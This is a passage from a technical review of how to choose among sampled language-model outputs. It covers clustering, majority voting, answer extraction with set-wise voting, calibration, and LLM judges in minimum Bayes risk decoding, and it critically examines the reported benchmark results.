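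These large gains are weak evidence that clustering chooses better answers. Clustering chooses the text that scores highest among texts of its own kind, and cluster optimality measures exactly that. If the encoder sorted every pool perfectly, clustering would score 100% by definition, even if all its choices were bad answers. The test therefore mainly measures how well the encoder recognises the types of structure it was trained on. The cut-off's smaller gain suggests that BERTScore and BLEURT scores alone are a poor guide to structure.

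### Results on ordinary instructions

A more useful test is whether the chosen answers are better when nobody has labelled the structure. Eikema and colleagues drew 30 unbiased samples per prompt from OLMo 2 13B and used BERTScore as the utility function, with the same thresholds and encoder as in the first test. The prompts came from two instruction collections, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), AlpacaEval has 805 questions and MT-Bench has 80, each with a follow-up.

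An LLM judge compared each chosen answer with an answer from another model. The opponent was text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table shows how often the judge preferred the chosen answer:

| Test | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first questions | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
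| MT-Bench, both questions | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The cut-off raised the win rate from 76.3% to 90.0%, or from 61 to 72 wins on 80 prompts, which is the main evidence that these methods improve real answers. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But it is the largest gap among nine comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The other changes are small. On AlpacaEval, clustering won about four more of the 805 comparisons, and the cut-off and structure embeddings each won about three fewer.

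The results for both questions cast further doubt on the cut-off. Each figure in that row averages the win rates on the first questions and the follow-ups. If the first-question results were the same in both tests, the cut-off won only 40 of the 80 follow-ups (50%), against 53 (66%) for ordinary MBR decoding. It would then have won 11 more first questions than ordinary MBR decoding but 13 fewer follow-ups. Structure embeddings would have won 56 follow-ups, which makes their results more consistent, though their overall gain of five wins in 160 could easily be due to chance.

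Eikema and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation leaves the model less uncertain, so the samples vary less and the selection method matters less. That could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding that the gains didn't clearly increase with the variety of the samples.

The choice of judge is another reason for caution. The judge, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, preferred a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model to GPT-4o in three-quarters of cases, even with ordinary MBR decoding. This is hard to believe, because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the same model scored 39.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a version of the benchmark with a stronger opponent and judge, while GPT-4o's smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 49.7.

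*Prometheus 2* (2024) reports that this judge agreed with people on 70.8% of the MT-Bench pairs in which they had a preference, and on 50.5% when ties were included. GPT-4 agreed with them on 79.9% of the pairs without ties. If the 7B judge erred at random on about 29% of pairs, a model that people always preferred would win only about 71% of its comparisons. A win rate of 90% therefore suggests that the judge was unusually accurate on these pairs or that it favoured something about OLMo's answers, such as their length. There were no human ratings to show which.

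### Clustering without labelled examples

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) describes a similar method, Embedding-Based Agreement, which needs no training. The method turns each sample into a vector with a general-purpose text encoder. It starts with every sample in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the closest two clusters, and uses the silhouette score to decide which stage of merging to keep. It then returns the sample closest to the centroid, or average vector, of the largest cluster.

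The tests covered competition mathematics, short Python programs and summaries of news articles. The table compares a random sample with the method's choice from 256 samples. Mathematics and code are scored by accuracy, and summaries by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 → 63.9 | 66.0 → 70.1 | 29.2 → 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0 → 78.8 | 79.9 → 80.6 | 29.5 → 30.3 |
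| Qwen3 8B | 84.5 → 89.9 | 83.5 → 88.1 | 27.8 → 28.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6 → 91.4 | 87.2 → 90.8 | 25.5 → 25.5 |

Ontalvilla and colleagues report gains over random choice of up to 17 points in mathematics, up to 4 in code and about 1 ROUGE-1 point in summarisation. The 17-point figure seems to come from a version that embeds only the final answer, which raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 52.8% to 69.2%. When whole outputs were embedded, the largest gain in mathematics was 12.4 points, for Llama 8B with a different encoder from the one used in the table. The gain in summarisation was at most 0.8 points, and Qwen3 32B gained nothing.

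Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that skips the clustering and returns the sample closest to the centroid of the whole pool. This is essentially MBR decoding with cosine similarity as the utility, so the comparison shows what clustering adds. For Llama 8B in mathematics, both rules scored 63.9%. For Qwen3 8B, clustering scored 89.9% and the simpler rule 85.3%. They call the two rules nearly equivalent, but the 4.6-point difference for Qwen3 8B is most of the method's gain over random choice.

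Samples far from the centre were much worse. Returning the one furthest from the pool's centroid cut Llama 8B's accuracy to 30.0%. A sample's similarity to the others is therefore a useful sign of correctness in mathematics, whether or not the samples are clustered.

ModeX, the method of Choi and Li, also chooses within a large cluster but measures similarity by shared words and word sequences. It treats the samples as a network, with stronger links between more similar texts, and tries to split the network in two without breaking many strong links. It keeps the larger part, repeats this until no clean split remains, and returns the text with the highest total similarity to the rest. With 16 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.0% in mathematics and from 69.9% to 75.6% in code. A reward model that scored each mathematics answer on its own reached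 82.0%.

Neither method has been tested on the kind of task that motivates this section. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and summaries of the same article tend to look alike. Ontalvilla and colleagues write that the samples often formed a few broad regions instead of sharply separated groups, and that dialogue and long-form writing still need testing. A general-purpose encoder may also group texts by topic or wording when what matters is whether they are questions or statements.

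### When the largest cluster is the wrong one

All of these methods favour large groups. That makes sense if the size of a group reflects how likely its answers are to be right or wanted, but this couldn't be tested on the labelled pools because every kind of text had exactly 25 samples. No kind was the largest, so a choice from any of them could count as cluster-optimal.

The best evidence on whether large groups of similar answers are right comes from tasks with short answers, where identical answers can be counted and clusters don't have to be estimated. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three reasoning models 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. The most common of 16 answers was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the other samples 43% of the time. Choosing perfectly among the same samples would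 therefore raise accuracy to 87.7%, and fixing the remaining errors would require generating new answers.

Voting does worse when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 hard science questions. Taking the most common answer raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

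These results are compatible because voting makes a model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer to a question and 50% give the same wrong one. The most common of 64 answers is then right only about 3% of the time. On other questions, the right answer has a narrow lead and voting makes it nearly certain to be chosen. These gains are large enough to outweigh the losses, even though the losses are more numerous.

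Even a very large cluster does not guarantee a right answer. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Both models are weak by 2026 standards and the questions were hard for them, so the figures show that agreement can mislead on questions at the edge of a model's ability, but they do not estimate how often it misleads in ordinary use.

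Stronger models may make fewer errors that agree more closely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, this collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

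For example, if five samples are wrong and three give 12 while two give 9, the index is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on one mathematics benchmark, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The largest cluster was therefore less likely to be wrong, but when it was wrong, the error was harder to detect from a lack of agreement.

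One alternative to counting matching answers is to have a model read the samples. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to study eight solutions to a problem and write a final one. On problems from a 2025 competition, single solutions were right 35.7% of the time, the most common answer 45.9% and the trained model's answer 50.0%. The model's advantage over voting was greatest when few solutions shared the most common answer, and it did about as well as voting when most solutions agreed. This method needs training problems with known answers, which are hard to find for emails and conversation.

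When answers differ in format or intent, the size of a cluster reflects how often the model produces that kind of answer. If a model writes paragraphs 80% of the time, paragraphs will usually form the largest cluster, even for users who would rather have a list. The methods of Eikema and colleagues can avoid a reply that is half email and half list, but they can't determine which one the user needs.

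The size of a cluster also depends on how the algorithm divides the samples. Suppose six of ten samples are emails and four are lists. If the algorithm separates three formal emails from three informal ones, the lists become the largest cluster. Chance also affects which cluster is largest. If a model writes emails 55% of the time and lists 45%, the lists will outnumber the emails in nearly a quarter of pools of 30 samples. Two runs of the same prompt could then return different formats, each with a good score.

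When the user or the program needs a particular format, stating that format in the prompt and discarding samples that don't follow it is safer. The largest cluster is more useful as a default when any format would do. If two clusters are nearly the same size and the difference between them matters, the program can offer the best answer from each or ask the user to choose.

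## Comparing extracted answers instead of whole texts

MBR decoding still compares whole texts after sorting samples into clusters, but the answer often matters more than the text around it. If someone asks which countries are the Baltic states, a list and a paragraph that name the same three countries give the same answer. A program can compare the names and ignore the wording.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, build a form of MBR decoding on this idea. It has four steps:

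1. Sample several outputs for the prompt.
2. Map each output to the kind of answer the task asks for, such as a label or a set of names.
3. Choose a distance $d(a, a')$ that measures how bad it is to answer $a$ when $a'$ is right.
4. Compute the answer with the lowest average distance to the extracted answers.

If $g$ is the mapping and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every possible answer, the result is

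$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d\big(a, g(y_j)\big)$$

The average distance is the expected loss. The main change from ordinary MBR decoding is that $\hat{a}$ need not appear in any sample. There is no good way to average paragraphs, but a program can easily combine sets or average probabilities.

Tomov and colleagues work out the best answer for five kinds of structure:

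| Structure | Distance | Best answer | Test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 if identical, otherwise 1 | Most frequent label | Trivia questions |
| Set | Number of items in only one of the two sets (Hamming distance) | Items in at least half of the samples | Questions with several answers |
| Graph of facts, such as "Paris – is capital of – France" | Number of links in only one of the two graphs | Links in at least half of the samples | News summaries |
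| Text vector | 1 minus the cosine | Average vector, rescaled to length 1 | Finnish–English translation |
| Probability distribution | KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the true distribution | Average distribution | Questions with several answers, each with a probability |

### Why the best set is a vote on each item

When the answers are labels, an answer's expected loss is the share of samples that give a different label, so the most frequent label has the lowest expected loss, as in majority voting.

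For sets, the Hamming distance counts each item separately, so we can decide on each item separately. Let $p_k$ be the share of samples that contain item $k$. Including the item costs $1 - p_k$ on average, because that is the share of samples without it. Leaving it out costs $p_k$. Including it is at least as good when $1 - p_k \le p_k$, or $p_k \ge 1/2$. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore

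$$\sum_k \min(p_k,\, 1 - p_k)$$

Suppose three samples name the Baltic states as {Estonia, Latvia}, {Estonia, Lithuania} and {Latvia, Lithuania}. Each country is in two of the three samples, so the rule returns all three, which is correct even though every sample was incomplete. This answer is at distance 1 from each sample. Each sample is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the others, so its average distance is 1.33.

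### When the best answer is empty

Tomov and colleagues also give an example in which the samples have nothing in common. A model asked which oceans border the USA answers {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}. Each ocean is in only a third of the samples, so the rule returns the empty set, which has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.33 for any single ocean.

They describe this as a way for the model to abstain when it is too uncertain. That is reasonable if a wrong item does as much harm as a missing one, and if the program displays an empty list as "no confident answer". But a user who sees only the empty list may conclude that no ocean borders the USA.

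The empty set is also a poor answer here. It has two errors against the example's reference answer, Pacific and Atlantic, while the three samples have one, one and three errors, or 1.67 on average. (Alaska also borders the Arctic Ocean, but adding it to the reference would still leave the empty set worse than the average sample.) The rule found the best answer under the model's own distribution, but that distribution wrongly allowed for only one correct ocean.

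The choice of distance matters as well. If leaving out a correct item costs $a$ and including a wrong one costs $b$, the rule should include an item when

$$p_k \ge \frac{b}{a+b}$$

When omissions carry twice the penalty of wrong items, the threshold is one-third and the rule returns all three oceans. Using F1 gives the same result, because the full list averages 0.5 against the three samples, compared with 0.33 for a single ocean and 0 for the empty set.

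A similar problem affects filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the usual measure counts an empty output as fully factual. They treat an empty output as a failure when the model's reference material contains the answer. They propose reporting the share of outputs that are not empty and the factuality of those outputs alone. Both figures would be useful for answers built by voting on each item.

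### Results on five kinds of answer

Tomov and colleagues tested two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 20 samples per prompt. The gains are clearest for questions with several answers. The error is the Hamming distance divided by the number of correct items, so lower is better, while a higher F1 is better:

| Model | Error, beam search | Error, most central sample | Error, combined answer | F1, beam search | F1, combined answer |
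|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.548 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.695 | 0.698 |

Ordinary MBR decoding would return the most central sample, the one with the lowest expected loss. Combining samples accounts for all of the improvement with Gemma 3 12B and roughly half to two-thirds with the other models. The gains were largest when the samples varied most. The method also reduced the error of a bigger model, Qwen2.5 72B, from 0.554 to 0.477.

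However, an empty answer always has an error of 1, because it misses every correct item. Beam search with Gemma 3 4B was therefore only slightly better than giving no answer, and greedy decoding with Qwen3 4B, at 1.045, was worse. Some of the improvement may come from dropping doubtful items, which lowers the error but may not be what a user wants. An empty answer has an F1 of 0, and F1 barely changed for three of the four models.

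The other tasks provide weaker evidence:

- **Trivia questions.** The most frequent answer was wrong about as often as the beam search answer, with differences of at most half a percentage point.
- **Translation.** An average vector has no text of its own, so Tomov and colleagues computed COMET for the sample closest to it. This is ordinary MBR decoding with cosine similarity, and the COMET scores were practically the same as for beam search.
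- **Summaries.** For Gemma 3 4B, the error on the graph of facts fell from 2.176 with beam search to 1.603. But an empty graph would score 1, better than every method in the test. F1 was higher than for beam search with all four models, but greedy decoding did better still with the two 4B models (0.229 against 0.224 for Gemma and 0.239 against 0.222 for Qwen). With the two larger models, another standard method, contrastive search, had the highest F1.
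- **Probabilities.** The KL divergence fell from 10.33 to 7.94 for Gemma 3 4B and from 6.76 to 5.03 for Qwen3 30B. A forecast that gives almost no probability to a correct answer gets a huge penalty, and averaging 20 forecasts makes this less likely.

In translation, the average vector was closer to the human reference than the beam search output was, with a cosine distance of 0.124 against 0.131 for Gemma 3 4B. This says little about translation quality. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of the sample vectors $\mathbf{h}_j$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is the reference vector, then

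$$\mathbf{r}^{\top}\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|} = \frac{1}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j$$

The length of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is below 1 whenever the samples differ, so the average vector scores higher than the average sample as long as the average cosine is positive. This is true even if no sample is a good translation.

### Correcting the shares first

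The ocean example went wrong because the samples were a bad guide to the truth. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to learn how often answers with a given pattern of shares are right. If items that appear in 60% of the samples are right only 40% of the time, the correction lowers their share to 40%, and the voting rule then leaves them out.

With the same four models, this reduced the error on questions with several answers from 0.74 to 0.62 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.54 to 0.49 for Qwen3 30B. Another task required the program to either answer a hard factual question or abstain. Without the correction, the rule did worse than a random sample for every model, for example −0.20 against −0.10 for Gemma 3 4B, where higher is better. The models were overconfident, and the uncorrected rule needed only a 25% share in favour of answering, while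 the corrected rule needed more than about 70%. The correction raised the score to 0.00 for three models, probably because the corrected rule almost always abstained.

Some of the gains are hard to explain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correction raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 80.1% to 89.7%, even though it uses only how the samples were divided among the options. The method also needs labelled examples for each task, and it may make some answers worse even though it improves results on average.

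### Expected loss as a measure of uncertainty

The lowest expected loss can also indicate when not to trust an answer. It is 0 when all the samples agree and rises as they move apart. Entropy, a more common measure of uncertainty, depends only on how the probability is divided among answers. Suppose half of the sampled ratings for an essay are 7 and half are 8. The entropy is the same as if half were 1 and half were 10. If the loss is the absolute difference between ratings, the lowest expected loss is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

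Tomov and colleagues show that this number is a lower bound on the model's average error. Let $a^*$ be the right answer and $a_j$ the answer in sample $j$. No answer has a lower expected loss than $\hat{a}$, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j d(\hat{a}, a_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j d(a^*, a_j)$$

The right-hand side is the average distance of the samples from the right answer. If the expected loss is high, the samples must therefore be far from the right answer on average, though $\hat{a}$ itself may be closer. A low expected loss doesn't guarantee that any of them are close, because they may all share the same mistake.

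To test the measure, they checked how much the average quality rose when they discarded the most uncertain answers, up to half of the total. A score of 1 means the measure discarded the worst answers first, and 0 means it did no better than chance. When they measured quality by Hamming distance on questions with several answers, expected loss scored 0.743 to 0.819, and the entropy of the extracted answers scored 0.585 to 0.804. Averaged over the four models, expected loss ranked first on four of the five structures. On trivia questions, it was about as good as existing measures.

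Part of this advantage comes from using the same distance to estimate uncertainty and to measure quality. For Gemma 3 4B's summaries, expected loss scored 0.677 when quality was measured by Hamming distance, and the next best method scored 0.222. When quality was measured by F1, expected loss scored 0.355, below an existing method's 0.388.

### Scoring outputs against possible states

Sometimes the user needs the text itself, but its value depends on something with only a few possibilities. A maths tutor can ask a student to explain a step, guide the student to the next one or reveal the answer. Daheim and Gurevych treat each such strategy as a possible state $\omega$ and choose the reply with the highest expected utility over the states:

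$$\hat{h} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, u(h, \omega)$$

The utility now measures how good reply $h$ is if strategy $\omega$ is the right one, so no reply gains from resembling the others. This fits the router example better, since the value of a reply there depended on whether the customer needed an email or a list of steps. With 32 replies and four strategies, a program also needs only 128 scores instead of up to 1,024.

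Suppose an LLM judge rates three replies from 0 to 4 under each strategy:

| Reply | Ask for an explanation (50%) | Guide to the next step (30%) | Reveal the answer (20%) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rule picks B. Planning only for the most likely strategy would lead to A, and maximising the worst case would lead to C, which is mediocre under every strategy.

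Daheim and Gurevych tested both rules on tutoring and on reviews of scientific papers, where the states are the scores a reviewer might give. A small Llama model estimated the probabilities of the states, and Qwen3 14B judged the utilities. For the worst-case rule, they used conformal prediction, which keeps a set of states meant to include the right one at least 95% of the time.

For tutoring, random samples averaged 0.858 on a separate reward model, replies with the highest expected utility averaged 0.892, and replies chosen by the worst-case rule averaged 0.809. The worst-case rule did badly because more than half of the sets included the strategies of revealing the answer or making a generic remark, so it favoured replies that suited those strategies, which are often poor teaching.

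Choosing reviews by expected utility improved all four quality measures for all three models. The largest gains were in how easily authors could act on the comments. For example, this score rose from 1.92 to 2.26 for Mistral's reviews of machine-learning papers. In a further test with those reviews, larger pools of up to 192 samples improved results under the expected-utility rule but worsened them under the worst-case rule.

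It is unclear how much the states contribute to these gains. The Llama model predicted the right review score only about 30% of the time. When Daheim and Gurevych replaced its predictions with ones based on human reviews, accuracy on one dataset rose to 58.6%, but the quality of the chosen reviews did not change significantly. The judge also rates general quality, so it may be responsible for most of the improvement. Comparing the rules with best-of-N using the same judge would help settle this, but Daheim and Gurevych compared them only with random samples and replies written by human teachers.

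### Extracting the answer and turning it back into prose

Extraction can introduce errors. Tomov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to extract sets of answers and other models to group equivalent labels and build graphs. They discarded outputs they could not parse, which they say were extremely rare. A wrong grouping is harder to notice. If 40% of the samples contain "Holland" and another 40% contain "the Netherlands", but the program counts these as different items, it will drop both, although 80% of the samples name the same country.

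Voting on each item can also produce a combination that breaks a rule. In the Baltic example, returning all three countries was right, but the same samples would still produce all three if the user had asked for two Baltic states to visit. A program can avoid this by considering only sets of two, but it has to be given the rule. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a way to build graphs by majority voting, warns that methods relying solely on language models are unsuitable when the graph must satisfy constraints.

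Turning the combined answer back into prose is also difficult. A set of countries can become a list. For summaries, Tomov and colleagues joined the extracted facts with full stops, which is enough for an automatic check but not for a reader.

The alternative is to have a language model write the final text. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, split 50 samples into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the groups that appeared often enough and asked the model to merge them. A higher cut-off gives fewer but more reliable facts, and they tuned it instead of fixing it at half of the samples.

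For questions whose answer is a list, the method skipped the rewriting and returned the items directly. With ChatGPT, this raised F1 from 15.4 for a single sample to 19.5, compared with 18.1 for choosing the most consistent sample. For ambiguous questions that need a longer answer, the share of correct short answers in the text rose from 37.1% to 44.1%. But merging the same number of groups picked at random reached 42.6%, so most of that gain came from including more material rather than from the vote.

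The rewriting step can add mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a process that splits biographies into claims, keeps the true ones and has Llama 3 8B merge them. The merged texts should have been entirely factual, but they scored 94.4% for factuality when the source text came from one model and 92.7% when it came from another. In a sample of 20 outputs with errors, merging had introduced the false claim in five. Thirukovalluru and colleagues' prompt carries a similar risk because it includes an instruction to add any missing details.

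Many open-ended tasks may have no suitable answer to extract. Two replies to a grieving friend could both map to "offers sympathy" even if one is kind and the other clumsy. Tomov and colleagues recommend their method mainly for tasks where the extracted answer is more useful than the wording.

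## Using a language model to judge each pair

Many open-ended tasks have no short answer to extract, so a program has to compare whole texts. An LLM judge can do this with the user's request in its prompt, whereas BERTScore and BLEURT don't take the request as input.

To compute $u(h, r)$, a program sends the judge four things:

1. the user's request, $x$
2. a rubric that defines each grade
3. the candidate, $h$
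4. a pseudo-reference, $r$, in the place of a reference answer

The judge writes a short explanation and a grade, usually a whole number. The grade is the utility, and the rest of MBR decoding stays the same.

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested this with Prometheus 2 7B, which grades from 1 to 5. They used one general rubric for every prompt, in which a 3 means mostly helpful with minor flaws and a 5 means completely accurate, with depth and creativity.

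A judge can in principle accept a good list even when the pseudo-reference is a paragraph, and give a low grade to a reply that breaks an instruction. In the router example, the pool had three emails, two lists and one compromise, and the prompt allowed only one format. The table shows made-up grades from two judges. The first mainly grades how well a reply does what the prompt asks, and the second mainly grades resemblance to the pseudo-reference:

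| | Task-focused judge | Resemblance-focused judge |
|---|---|---|
| Email or list against the same format | 4 | 4 |
| Email against a list, or the reverse | 3 | 1 |
| Email or list against the compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Compromise against anything | 2 | 3 |
| **Average for an email** | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| **Average for a list** | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| **Average for the compromise** | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The task-focused judge ranks the compromise last, while the other judge picks it, as BLEURT did. The wording of the prompt can lead a judge to either result. When Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 models as judges, they described the pseudo-reference in the prompt as the best possible answer from a human expert and told the judge that a good answer should "share the content and style of the reference answer". That wording seems risky for a pool with several formats.

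### Results on ordinary instructions

Wu and colleagues sampled 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3 from five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o then evaluated the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it compared them with GPT-4's answers, with a correction for length, and on MT-Bench it graded them from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding:

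| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, points | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with a sentence embedder | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |

A gain of 3.62 points is substantial, since going from the 7B to the 13B version of Llama 2 under greedy decoding raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.6 points. All five models improved on both benchmarks, with the largest gains on writing tasks and smaller ones on mathematics and code. The embedder's poor result may be specific to that embedder, since another one produced a gain of 1.60 points on the two models Wu and colleagues tried it with.

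For Llama 2 70B, the win rate levelled off at about 20 candidates. It rose with temperature up to about 1.0 and then fell quickly as the candidates got worse, so 0.3 was probably not the best temperature for this model.

Volunteers compared Llama 2 70B's greedy answers with those chosen by MBR and by best-of-N, in 60 cases each. They preferred the MBR answer in 18 cases and the greedy answer in 10, with 32 ties. They preferred the best-of-N answer in 13 cases and the greedy answer in 11, with 36 ties. These results agree with GPT-4o's judgments, but a gap as large as 18 to 10 would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

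The judge's ranking also correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o graded Llama 3 8B's candidates for the same prompts, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the Prometheus averages and 0.14 with the averages from the best judge tested. Candidates from one model often differ little in quality, which makes a high correlation hard to reach.

### Does the pseudo-reference help the judge?

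MBR decoding beat best-of-N with each of the six judges that Wu and colleagues tried. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the average MT-Bench gain was 0.41 for MBR decoding and 0.06 for best-of-N. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade better with a reference, or that averaging many grades smooths out mistakes.

The second explanation could account for much of the gap. Best-of-N gives each candidate one grade. With 30 candidates and only five possible grades, several will often tie for first place. MBR decoding averages about 30 grades per candidate, which breaks most ties. Grading each candidate 30 times without a reference would make the comparison fairer.

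Best-of-N also did well with a scorer that gives finer-grained scores. With the reward model Starling-RM-7B, it improved MT-Bench scores by 0.34 using one call per candidate, slightly more than MBR decoding with Prometheus did. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) combines the two approaches by building a reward model's score into the similarity function.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked 11 open models which of two answers was better, with and without a reference answer, and compared their verdicts with people's. Average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% when the models received a reference written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and explicit advice on how to use it. Weaker judges benefited most. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

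A pseudo-reference comes from the model being evaluated, so it may be no better than the candidate. In the closest test by Shi and colleagues, each judge wrote its own reference first, which raised accuracy from 72.3% to 73.3%. When GPT-4o wrote the reference and the prompt was otherwise the same, accuracy was 74.0%. So even a modest reference may help a little, but most of the larger gain required a strong reference and a better prompt.

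References can also mislead a judge when many answers are valid. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. When the judges had access to the article, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, though a reference helped on questions with a single answer. The judges weren't choosing the best summary, but the result suggests a risk for MBR decoding, where a judge of summaries would normally receive both the article and another summary.

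Incomplete references cause similar problems. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that people considered correct but that did not match incomplete references. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.291 to 0.339 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.645 to 0.780.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge using its own wrong answer as the reference penalises answers that may be right. In MBR decoding, this could happen whenever most of the samples share a mistake. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a judge's own knowledge overrides the reference. Overriding the reference is a fault when the reference is known to be right, but it could be useful in MBR decoding, where the reference is only another sample.

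### Why BERTScore still beat greedy decoding

When Eikema and colleagues mixed different kinds of text in one pool, BERTScore usually failed to select the text that would have won among texts of its own kind. But in a test by Wu and colleagues, selecting outputs with BERTScore beat greedy decoding for all five models on AlpacaEval and for three of the five on MT-Bench.

These results are consistent, because an answer can be better than the greedy answer without being the best of its kind.

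The pools probably differed as well. Eikema and colleagues' pools had 25 texts of every kind, while Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes common choices even more common. If a single token decides whether an answer is a paragraph (80%) or a list (20%), that temperature changes the probabilities to about 99% and 1%, and roughly three-quarters of pools of 30 would contain only paragraphs. BERTScore would then rarely have to compare texts in different formats. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues don't report how many texts of each format were in each pool.

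A more recent test supports part of it. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew 64 answers per prompt from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and clustered them by meaning. They examined the clusters in detail for one model, Qwen2.5 3B, and found that nearly all its answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one cluster. Returning the most central answer of the largest cluster raised no model's grades by more than 0.30 points out of 10. In mathematics, where the answers varied more, choosing from the largest cluster raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points.

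The lack of variety seems to come from instruction tuning. Answers from a 7B model in the same family varied just as little, while the 3B model's answers were diverse before instruction tuning. Raising the temperature didn't help, because the loss in quality outweighed the gain from extra variety by 0.64 points.

However, Ahmed and Elafifi used a general-purpose encoder, without the extra training on structure that Eikema and colleagues gave theirs. A list and a paragraph with the same content might therefore have ended up in the same cluster. The test shows that the outputs varied little in content, but not whether they varied in format.

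Some of BERTScore's gain may also come from sampling rather than selection. Wu and colleagues found that a single sample from Llama 2 7B and 70B, drawn with a 50% nucleus cut-off and the same temperature, beat greedy decoding by 1.5 points on average, while BERTScore gained 1.7 on those two models. With a 90% cut-off, closer to how they drew the candidates, a single sample gained only 0.4. A direct test would run BERTScore on the same prompts at temperatures of 0.3 and 1, and count the formats in each pool of candidates.

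### What the judging costs

With 30 candidates, MBR decoding needs 870 grades to choose one answer, and the judge writes an explanation for each grade. Eikema and colleagues call this computationally prohibitive.

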